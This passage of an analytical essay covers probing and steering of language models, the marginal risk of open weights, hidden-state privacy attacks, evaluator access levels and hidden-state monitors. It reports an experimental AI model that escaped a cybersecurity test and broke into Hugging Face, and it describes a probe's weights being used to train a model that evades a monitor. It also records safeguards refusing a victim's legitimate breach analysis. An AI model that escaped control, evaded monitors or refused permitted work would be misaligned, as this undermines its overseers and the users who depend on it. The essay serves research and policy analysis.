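In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering in models that work with proteins instead of text. They trained models from scratch using the ESM-2 design, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some on all the data, some on data without viral proteins, and some on data without proteins from selected groups of viruses.

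The filters worked selectively, and their effect grew with the size of the model. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the models' predictions of how mutations affect proteins and laboratory measurements. In the largest model, removing the viral proteins lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 and hardly changed it for other proteins. However, much of this drop came from a single family of viruses, and several other families showed almost no change.

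Fine-tuning on the missing proteins almost completely restored performance. For the largest model, recovering the ability to predict missing parts of viral proteins cost $47 to $79 in computing time. Recovering the mutation predictions cost less. Larger models cost more to restore, so cost might become an obstacle for models much larger than these.

These costs exclude finding the data, which is easy for proteins because most known sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost only about $50, so computing was cheap in both studies. How hard a filter is to undo therefore seems to depend mainly on whether the attacker can get the missing data.

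Maiwald and colleagues also tested readout by training linear probes on the filtered models' attention weights to predict which distant parts of a protein touch each other. In the largest model, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the probe's precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points, so filtering only slightly reduced what a reader could extract. Like the probes on Evo 2, these probes got much of their information from patterns that a model can learn without seeing the excluded viruses.

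Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some differences between sizes could be due to chance. They also scored the models' predictions about proteins, and no one has established how a change in these scores relates to a person's ability to cause harm.

### When a reading becomes a tool for writing

A linear probe's weights form a vector, w, as long as the model's hidden state, h(x). Anyone who can run the model can therefore use w as a steering vector, by replacing h(x) with h(x) + αw, where α sets the strength. Barez and colleagues give this as one standard way to obtain a steering direction. Someone can use the same vector to trigger an alarm, by taking its dot product with h(x), or to change the model's behaviour, by adding it to h(x).

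Adding w doesn't always change the model's behaviour, because the probe may have found information the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues warn that even when the behaviour changes, the effect can come through an unintended pathway, and that a direction found for one task or model may fail on another.

A steering vector can also become a permanent edit. Adding a vector is the same as changing a bias, so someone can save it as part of the model and share the result as a new checkpoint. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, this would add about 8 kilobytes to a file of roughly 16 gigabytes. People who downloaded the checkpoint might not know they were using a steered model.

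Studying a model's internals can also guide edits to its weights. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", the paper that introduced ROME, first uses causal tracing to find the layers that matter most for a fact, then edits the weights of a layer in that range. Causal tracing changes hidden states during a run and measures how the output responds. It therefore does more than read the model's states, but it leaves the weights unchanged and is used to locate information.

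Training and running a probe is read-only, but the probe's weights can also be used as a vector that is added to the model's internal states to try to steer it. How easily someone can do this depends partly on their access. A host can refuse to add the vector, but someone with downloaded weights can add it with a few more lines of code. Publishing the weights of a probe for an open model therefore gives everyone a steering vector to try. If only the probe's accuracy is published, others would have to train a similar probe themselves, which they may be able to do if they have the same data.

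### What a probing paper can fairly claim

Researchers who only train probes on public checkpoints change none of the model's weights, produce no new version of the model and leave its output as it was. If they write the prompts themselves or use public texts, they also expose nobody's private messages.

Researchers should also say what they are releasing, because the probe's weights, the labels and the saved hidden states have different uses. A short statement could cover most of this: "We trained linear probes on hidden states from a public checkpoint. We did not change its weights or intervene while it was running. We are releasing the test scores and code, but not the trained probes." If the researchers also steered the model to check their results, they should say so and not describe the whole study as read-only.

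A paper that reports probe results should state the labels, layer and accuracy behind each one, and should not imply that the model uses the information the probe detects. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since another layer, a more complex probe or more labels might give a better result.

Probing also reveals little about what the model could do after fine-tuning, as Wei and colleagues' results for Evo 2 suggest. Estimating how dangerous a checkpoint could become requires trying to make it dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

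## If an attacker can fine-tune anyway, does a readout method add risk?

A readout method usually adds little risk if the attacker has downloaded the weights and wants something from the model itself. They can already fine-tune it, which often gives them more than reading its hidden states would. This is a common and good defence of probing research, but it fails when the attacker wants another person's text, or can see hidden states but not weights. It is also weaker when reading hidden states takes far fewer resources than retraining, or when findings from an open model apply to a closed one.

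### Marginal risk

The defence depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release or publication adds to what attackers could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what they would do and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
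3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps for assessing marginal risk to two threats. They judged the marginal risk to be low for software that searches for security flaws automatically, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune open image models, some of which ran on a phone, to depict a particular person. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some steps. On their own, those six studies did not show that open models add risk, though they were not necessarily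 wrong.

Such judgements go out of date. In September 2026, an American AI developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as the closed model Mythos Preview, according to a joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release.

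Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework covers only threats somebody has thought of and doesn't weigh risks against benefits. The framework alone therefore isn't enough to decide whether to release something.

### Compared with what?

The answer also depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several that AI companies could use, such as human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that companies are often unclear about which kind they mean. If each company compares its new model with the riskiest one already available, every release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

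OpenAI tested gpt-oss against a baseline of existing models. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI could do little about an open model after releasing it. They concluded that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk" over existing open-weight models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, objects that this baseline keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

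Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, allowed themselves to weaken some safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. This could increase the total risk, because some harms grow with the number of users and people can combine two models to do something neither could do alone. A company may also misjudge a competitor's model, since it can't see all of that model's safeguards.

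A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* rejects the standard more bluntly. It argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people, and that ten companies each adding 1% to the risk in a month would together add 10%. The post concedes that the risks from similar models overlap, so the total would be less than their sum. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supports measuring marginal risk but recommends first setting a fixed limit on how much risk is tolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that comparing each open release with the last one is especially unwise, because nobody can withdraw published weights.

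Many developers don't make the comparison. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed standards for evaluation, and most met none. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

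The same problem arises on a smaller scale with interpretability papers. A probe that is slightly more accurate than last year's adds little risk compared with last year's, but ten such improvements could together add a lot. A fairer assessment would also compare the new probe with what an attacker could do without any probes.

### The argument in full

The defence of probing research has four premises:

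- The attacker wants an ability or some knowledge inside the model.
- The attacker already has the model's weights.
- Changing the weights gives the attacker at least as much as reading the hidden states, at a similar cost.
- Any harm is limited to that model.

If all four hold, as they often do, publishing a readout method gives the attacker nothing important that they didn't already have. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that altering an open model's behaviour costs a few thousand dollars in computing. It can cost far less for the small models that most probing papers study.

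The argument assumes the weights have already been released, so it doesn't show that releasing them was wise, and it can't justify a later release by the same developer. It also treats reading a model's internal states and retraining the model as alternatives, although an attacker could use one to guide the other.

### When the attacker wants someone else's text

Fine-tuning a model doesn't reveal what someone else typed into another copy of it. If an attacker has obtained the hidden states the model computed from that text, a readout method may be the only way to recover it. A new readout method should then be compared with existing prompt inversion methods, which already recover many short prompts word for word.

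The attacker may not need the full text. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) studies models that store a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates as it reads. The researchers trained classifiers on selected numbers from this state to predict private facts and traits of the person who wrote the text. They varied how many numbers the observer could see and how much noise the numbers contained. In separate experiments, they tried to infer private information, such as a person's age, from a processor's power use.

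Słowikowski and Majewski extend the warning about stored hidden states to services that turn a customer's text into a list of numbers for search. A company that deletes its customers' messages but keeps these numbers may still be storing much of what the customers wrote.

### When the attacker can see hidden states but not weights

Some people, such as the outside auditor that Dong and colleagues describe, can read a model's internal states but can't change the model. A better readout method can increase what they are able to do, because they can't fine-tune the model instead.

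*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) tests this in a system that keeps the first layers on the user's machine. The paper argues that keeping those layers' weights from the server protects against exact inversion methods. But when the researchers trained a simple classifier on about 1,100 pairs of hidden states and tokens, it recovered about 59% of tokens with two layers on the user's machine, about 44% with four, and about 35% with eight. With only 221 test examples, the results varied by about 10% between runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even 35% is high enough to matter if the text is confidential.

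A host can make such training harder by refusing test prompts, but an attacker who has used the system as an ordinary customer may already have some matching tokens and hidden states.

### When reading is much cheaper than retraining

Probing usually takes much less computing than fine-tuning, but it can save little money. On Evo 2, a probe almost matched the mutation predictions of a model fine-tuned for 28.9 hours. Kapoor and colleagues quote a 2024 price of $1.80 an hour for renting one kind of graphics processor. At that price, the fine-tuning would have cost about $52. A newer processor would cost more to rent, but the cost of fine-tuning would still be too low to stop many attackers.

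Computing is only part of the cost, because the laboratory measurements that the probe needed could cost far more than $52 to produce. A probe saves an attacker the most when the model is very large and the labels are free. A published probe could help someone who can afford only to run the model.

A model that resists retraining could be another exception. If fine-tuning can't bring out some piece of knowledge but a probe can read it, the probe adds risk. This combination seems uncommon. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning but probably contained little for a probe to find, and most unlearned models don't resist fine-tuning for long. If developers learn to make models that keep dangerous knowledge but can't be retrained to use it, researchers will need to assess probes for those models more carefully.

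### When closed products contain open models

A closed product may run on a model that anyone can download. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models. According to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one Qwen model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

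Outsiders often can't tell which model a product uses. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Kapoor and colleagues warn that if many products depend on the same model, they may all fail in the same way, though customising open models can reduce this risk. Weaknesses that researchers find in open models sometimes carry over to closed ones.

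A probe is harder to transfer to a deployed model because it needs hidden states. Someone who chats with Airbnb's assistant receives only text, so they can't apply a Qwen probe. But if an intruder copied the assistant's hidden states, a probe or inversion method developed on the public version of Qwen would give them a useful start, because fine-tuning usually changes hidden states only slightly.

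### Do different models represent text in similar ways?

A probe trained on one model could also work on an unrelated model if both arranged information in similar ways. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and others proposed in 2024, is that well-trained models come to do this. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) illustrates the idea with the sentences "I love your dog" and "I love my cat". Different models turn the same sentence into different numbers, but according to the hypothesis, the similarity between the two sentences should be roughly the same in each model.

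Suppose one model places texts about dogs, cats and taxes at (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4), and another places them at (0, 3), (−1, 3) and (−4, 0). None of the points match, but both sets form a triangle with sides of 1, about 4.2 and 5, because the second triangle is the first one turned by 90 degrees. Someone with both sets could match the points by shape, without knowing which text produced which point.

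Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did something similar with text embeddings. A text embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole passage, and many companies store embeddings in databases for search. They imagine an attacker who has stolen such a database but has no access to the model that produced the embeddings. The attacker has a different embedding model and knows only the general kind of text the passages contain, for example that they are in English.

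The method, vec2vec, trains a network to translate embeddings from the unknown model into the format of the known one. It trains a second network to distinguish the translations from real embeddings, and trains the translator to make them harder to distinguish. The training also rewards the translator for preserving the similarities between passages and for keeping an embedding close to its original value when it is translated into the other format and back. The two sets of embeddings came from different passages, so the training data never included the same text in both formats.

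For each translated embedding, the researchers looked for the closest match among up to 8,192 real ones. With text like that used in training, that match was correct 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. For medical records, the figure ranged from 1% to 100%. Translating to or from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, worked at best 72% of the time and sometimes not at all.

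Jha and colleagues then tried to reconstruct text from the translations. GPT-4o judged that, for some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of 50 company emails. The reconstructions were rough but could include names, dates and financial details. The attack needs a large database. In one test, 81% of matches were correct with 50,000 stolen embeddings, but only 1% were correct with 10,000.

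This is strong evidence that what attackers learn from one embedding model can help them with another, but weaker evidence about chatbots. Most of the embedding models had fewer than 300 million weights, and their developers had trained them specifically to give similar passages similar numbers. A chatbot also has a separate hidden state for every token at every layer.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested ordinary language models. They fitted a formula that converts a large model's hidden state, H, into an approximation of a smaller model's hidden state, h:

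h ≈ P·H + c

Here P is a matrix and c is a list of numbers. Replacing h with P·H + c turns the small model's probe, w·h + b, into w·(P·H + c) + b, which is a linear probe for the large model. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on a 70-million-weight model was about as accurate on a related 160-million-weight model as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Steering vectors that change the language of a response also transferred from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, but they worked well for some languages and poorly for others. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also reports steering a larger Gemma model with vectors learned on a smaller one.

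Each pair of models in Chen and colleagues' study came from the same family and was trained on the same data. To fit the formula, the researchers also needed both models' hidden states for the same texts, which the main closed APIs don't provide. Without matched hidden states, an attacker would have to use a method like vec2vec, which still requires a large collection of the closed model's hidden states. A probe trained on Llama is therefore of little use against Claude to an attacker who has only Claude's written answers.

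### Two worked verdicts

The six steps give different results for two typical projects. The first trains a truthfulness probe, which predicts from a public checkpoint's hidden states whether a statement such as "Paris is in Spain" is true. The second develops a better prompt-inversion method.

| Step | Truthfulness probe | Prompt-inversion method |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone uses the probe to make a model more deceptive | Someone with stolen or shared hidden states reads a stranger's prompt |
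| Existing risk | Anyone with the weights can train the model to give false answers | Existing methods already recover many prompts |
| Existing defences | Few, once the weights are public | Encryption, limited access and running the model locally |
| Added risk | Very little | Depends on whether the method works where earlier ones failed |
| Ease of defence | A company can keep its own alarms private | Companies can protect hidden states as they protect text, or stop sharing them |
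| Main uncertainty | Whether a product relies on the same probe | Who stores or shares hidden states |

**The truthfulness probe** is safe to publish in most cases. The model and the statements used to test it are public, and someone who wants a dishonest model can get one more directly by fine-tuning. The probe may also be useful, since Dong and colleagues cite several studies in which hidden states were a good indicator of false answers. Publishing it might not be safe if a company used the same probe to monitor a product, because an attacker might then use the published weights to train a model that evades it. In that case, the researchers could publish the probe's accuracy and keep its weights private.

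**The prompt-inversion method** needs a more careful review, even if an attacker could fine-tune the model anyway. A method that recovers ten-token prompts from GPT-2 slightly faster adds almost no risk, because SIPIT already recovers them. But one that works without the weights, from a single hidden state, or despite noise that stopped earlier attacks could expose people whose text was previously safe. A simpler method can also add risk by lowering the skill an attacker needs. *What Does the Server See?* reports that a much simpler attack matched the best previous reconstructions in split inference.

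Publishing such a result can still be right, because companies that believe their hidden states are unreadable have little reason to protect them. But the researchers should first find out which deployed systems expose hidden states their method can read, and give the operators time to fix them before releasing the code.

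## What do providers protect by keeping internals closed, and what does it cost?

A provider that runs a model on its own machines can withdraw it, fix it, keep records of how people use it and monitor its hidden states while it works. Publishing the weights gives up these controls. Withholding the hidden states is a separate decision and protects less. It mainly protects the weights, which someone could work out from enough internal data, and any private text that the states came from. A provider could show evaluators the hidden states and still be able to switch the model off. Keeping everything closed weakens outside testing, leaves customers dependent on rules the provider can change, and prevents other researchers from repeating the provider's experiments.

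### What a host can still do after release

| Control | Model on the provider's machines | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the model | The provider can cut off every user at once | Existing copies keep working |
| Fixing a fault | Every user gets the fix | Only people who install the new version get it |
| Logging and limiting use | The provider can keep records and close accounts | Whoever runs the model decides |
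| Monitoring hidden states | Customers can't remove the monitor | Whoever runs the model can delete it |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and customers lost access the same day.

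The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier in place for every user. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have published the classifier too, but people running their own copies of the model would not have had to use it.

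Anthropic also keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to detect and study attempts to get around the safeguards. It admits that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". The records are also another store of private text that an intruder could steal.

A government can also use the host's power to switch off a model. Anthropic objected that other public models, including much weaker ones, could find the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but independent critics also disliked how the government had acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it did not rest on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the policy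 analyst Adam Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of explicit authority from Congress.

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* that the government still hadn't published its framework for such decisions, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released, whether the reason is good or bad.

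### Monitors on hidden states

Providers mostly monitor models by reading what they write, including their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for also monitoring hidden states. As models improve, they may do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor on hidden states can detect things that never appear in the text.

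The monitor that needs the least compute is a linear probe. On Llama 3 8B, it would need 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for the model itself. Anthropic's production monitors are based on a newer kind of tool that translates internal activity into text, like the natural language autoencoders described earlier. These tools are likely to need more compute because a language model has to write each description. Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so Anthropic still needs its classifiers, logs and other safeguards. Outside researchers can't measure how often the monitors miss something because they don't have access to Claude's hidden states.

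A company that runs an open-weight model can also install monitors. It might use a probe to detect false answers, for example, and would have no reason to remove it. Publishing the weights matters most for people who don't want to be monitored, because they can delete the probe or fine-tune the model until the probe stops reacting.

Monitoring requires the provider to run the model, but doesn't strictly require keeping the hidden states secret. Secrecy helps because a customer who could see the hidden states the monitor uses might learn how to avoid triggering it.

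### Hugging Face's breach investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and stolen several credentials. The company wanted to use language models to analyse the attacker's log, which contained over 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from someone planning one.

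The security team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model there also kept the log, including the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face does not name the models that refused. Fortune (2026) describes one unnamed model from a leading American company, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a later news account, names Claude Opus and Fable. The attacker was an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, so keeping its weights closed did not prevent the attack. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, Hugging Face learned the attacker's identity five days after its own announcement, when OpenAI published it.

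The case shows how much a customer depends on the provider's rules, but it doesn't show that the rules were wrong. Hugging Face writes that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other companies to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. A small company may not have the hardware for this.

A provider could also relax its safeguards for people it has checked, as Anthropic does for the partners who use Mythos 5. That only helps a defender who got approval before the attack. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, proposes letting customers prove with each request who they are and where their data came from, so that a provider could make a narrow exception. OpenMined is promoting its own system, which it is still testing. But it correctly points out that the provider refused because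 it couldn't check who was asking, not because the model couldn't do the work.

Hosted access to a model's internals would have made no difference to Hugging Face's investigation, which required running a model but not reading its hidden states.

### Weaker tests and results that nobody can repeat

Most outside assessments of leading AI companies rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. When a company offers more, it usually does so under an individual contract whose terms outsiders rarely see. The company can influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

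Outside evaluators can have very little time to test a model before its release. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Text-only access limits them further. They can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and testing with prompts has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, such as the planted trigger that MacDiarmid and colleagues detected from hidden states.

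Evaluators also have to take some things on trust. When METR, another testing organisation, assessed an OpenAI model, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could report this assurance but not the results behind it.

Replication is harder still. Other researchers can apply Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method to open models, but they can't check its results on Claude Opus 4.6. No one can repeat the measurement of ada and babbage's widths either, because OpenAI has retired both models. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies keep a model available to evaluators after replacing it, partly so that others can repeat a test on the same version. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model by saving a copy.

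### The 2026 argument over open weights

Chinese companies now make many of the most widely used open-weight models, and the American debate about open models is now also about trade policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described sanctions as "on the table". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning the government against broad restrictions on open models.

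Cost is part of the case for open models. An essay in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a leading model, and that many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. It also predicts that restricting American open models would lead the rest of the world to adopt Chinese ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. It responds to a critic who believes that open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models and will end with the state supplying AI as a public service.

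Political pressure on closed providers may have strengthened the case for openness. OpenMined cites reports that the government's influence over releases is pushing some developers towards open weights, because no one can force a provider to switch off a model that it doesn't host.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that developers can't recall published weights, that users can remove the built-in safeguards, and that current rules aren't designed for either problem. It doesn't conclude that all advanced models should stay closed. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers, like developers of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

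The strongest argument for caution is that a developer can publish a closed model later but can't take back an open one. For hidden states, the strongest argument for openness is that outside researchers have done almost all their work on open-weight models. The experiments that showed how easily someone can reconstruct a prompt from hidden states used models such as Llama and Gemma. Companies with closed models can use those findings to protect their own customers. A ban on open weights would make such problems harder to discover, although already published models would remain available.

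The strength of these arguments depends on the model. Researchers can learn a great deal about hidden states from a model with 8 billion weights that adds little to anyone's ability to cause harm. That is a good reason to keep small models open, but it does not by itself justify publishing the weights of the most capable ones.

### Access levels for outside evaluators

Providers can give outside evaluators more access than customers get, without publishing anything. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

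| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Text only, but including versions without safeguards, versions from earlier in training, and the model's written reasoning | Also log-probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, and the responses of safety classifiers | Also full access to hidden states, logits and gradients, and fine-tuning with any training objective |
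| Information | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, and how the safeguards work | Also how the company ran its own tests | Also detailed training data, full internal test reports and the thresholds of safety filters |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What evaluators can find | Obvious weaknesses and a rough measure of ability | More precise scores and a better estimate of what the model could do after fine-tuning | Hidden behaviours, and abilities that the model conceals during tests |
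| What could leak | Details of the safeguards | The model's width and weaknesses in its safety classifiers | Parts of the weights, training methods and the details of safety filters |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large improvements in ability | Major advances, or releases that depend on the test results |

Log-probabilities make scores more precise because the evaluator doesn't have to estimate each score from repeated answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time. An evaluator who can see only the text would need about 2,000 answers to estimate that rate within two percentage points with 95% confidence. If the answer is a single token, the evaluator can calculate the rate from its log-probability, −1.204, after one run.

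Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now, since ordinary contracts and technical controls can handle most of the risks. They acknowledge that an access level's benefits depend on having all its parts. Extra information is of little use to an evaluator with only a few days to read it, and full details of the training data can't replace hidden states in the search for a backdoor.

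The taxonomy is slightly inconsistent about activations, which affects anyone who wants to train a probe. It classes observing activations as grey-box access but leaves this out of its list for AL2, the grey-box level. Hidden states appear only in AL3, together with gradients and the power to change the model's internal states. A company could reasonably offer something in between, such as letting an evaluator run a few approved probes, which reveals much less about the model than full access to its gradients.

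Downloading an open-weight model gives evaluators the same access to the model itself as AL3, with no time limit, but often less information than AL1 requires. The developer may not have disclosed its test results or what was in the training data. If evaluators get the model only when everyone else does, they can't influence the decision to release it.

### What "appropriate" access means in the EU

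The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code allows a company to meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" methods, but doesn't define these terms. They match best practice to AL1, the state of the art to AL2 and more innovative methods to AL3.

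The match is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation. The 20 business days come directly from the Code, which treats that period as appropriate for most evaluations, but other parts are inferences. For example, Measure 3.5 requires companies to give evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should get the same access before release because the costs and security risks are similar. This is sensible, but a company could argue that the drafters would have included such a requirement if they had wanted one.

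Charnock and colleagues based AL2 on access that companies had already given. Companies had at various times offered custom fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over sampling, and OpenAI and Anthropic had given British and American government testers access to several versions of their safety classifiers. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed model with white-box access. On their reading, a company could therefore match the state of the art without showing outside evaluators any hidden states. They add that matching best practice, or even the state of the art, won't necessarily be enough to comply with the Code.

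The meaning of "appropriate" has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when, as OpenMined explains, the European Commission gained the power to request documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order corrections and impose fines. These powers cover open-weight models too. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain paperwork, but not those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

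### Letting evaluators read hidden states without taking the weights

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service, shows that remote access to hidden states can work. A researcher writes an experiment with the NNsight library, which sends it to NDIF as a set of instructions. NDIF's servers carry them out while the model runs and return the values the researcher asked to save. Several researchers can share one copy of a large model without downloading it.

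However, NDIF hosts open-weight models, so it doesn't have to keep their weights secret. A company with a closed model would have to limit what its service returns. Customers who see only logits can recover the last layer, W, only up to an unknown change of coordinates. An evaluator who sees the final hidden states as well can calculate W itself. In the toy model from the section on closed APIs, the hidden states for prompts 1 and 2 are (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the logits for "Paris" are 6 and 2. If the row for "Paris" is (p, q), then:

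3p + q = 6

p + 2q = 2

The only solution is p = 2 and q = 0, which is the correct row. For Llama 3 8B, each row has 4,096 unknowns, so the hidden states and logits for 4,096 sufficiently varied tokens would be enough to solve for the row, apart from rounding errors.

The same calculation works for any matrix if the host returns both its inputs and its outputs. The longest input to a matrix in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 numbers, so complete records for about that many tokens, or a few dozen pages of text, could reveal the matrices in all 32 layers. A host can prevent this by returning only the hidden states between layers, since the nonlinear steps within each layer make the calculation much harder. It can also cap how much data each evaluator downloads. The weights of Llama 3 8B fill about 16 gigabytes, and an evaluator would have to download at least roughly that much to copy them all.

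A host can reveal even less by training and running the evaluator's probe on its own servers and returning only the scores. For 1,000 tokens, that means returning 1,000 numbers instead of about 4.1 million. The scores still reveal a little about the hidden states. On prompt 1 in the toy model, a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 returns 3, and one with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 returns 1, so the two scores together give the whole hidden state, (3, 1). Doing the same for Llama 3 8B would take 4,096 such probes, and a host could prevent it by limiting the number of probes per text.

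Hosted access exposes nobody else's text if evaluators use their own prompts, but evaluators who study hidden states from real conversations may be able to reconstruct what users wrote, as the curious auditor did in Dong and colleagues' experiments. Returning only scores would also reduce this risk.

Remote evaluators also have to trust that the host is running the right model. A dishonest company could connect them to a safer version than the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits, ranging from today's best practice to an audit that could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, both technically and organisationally.

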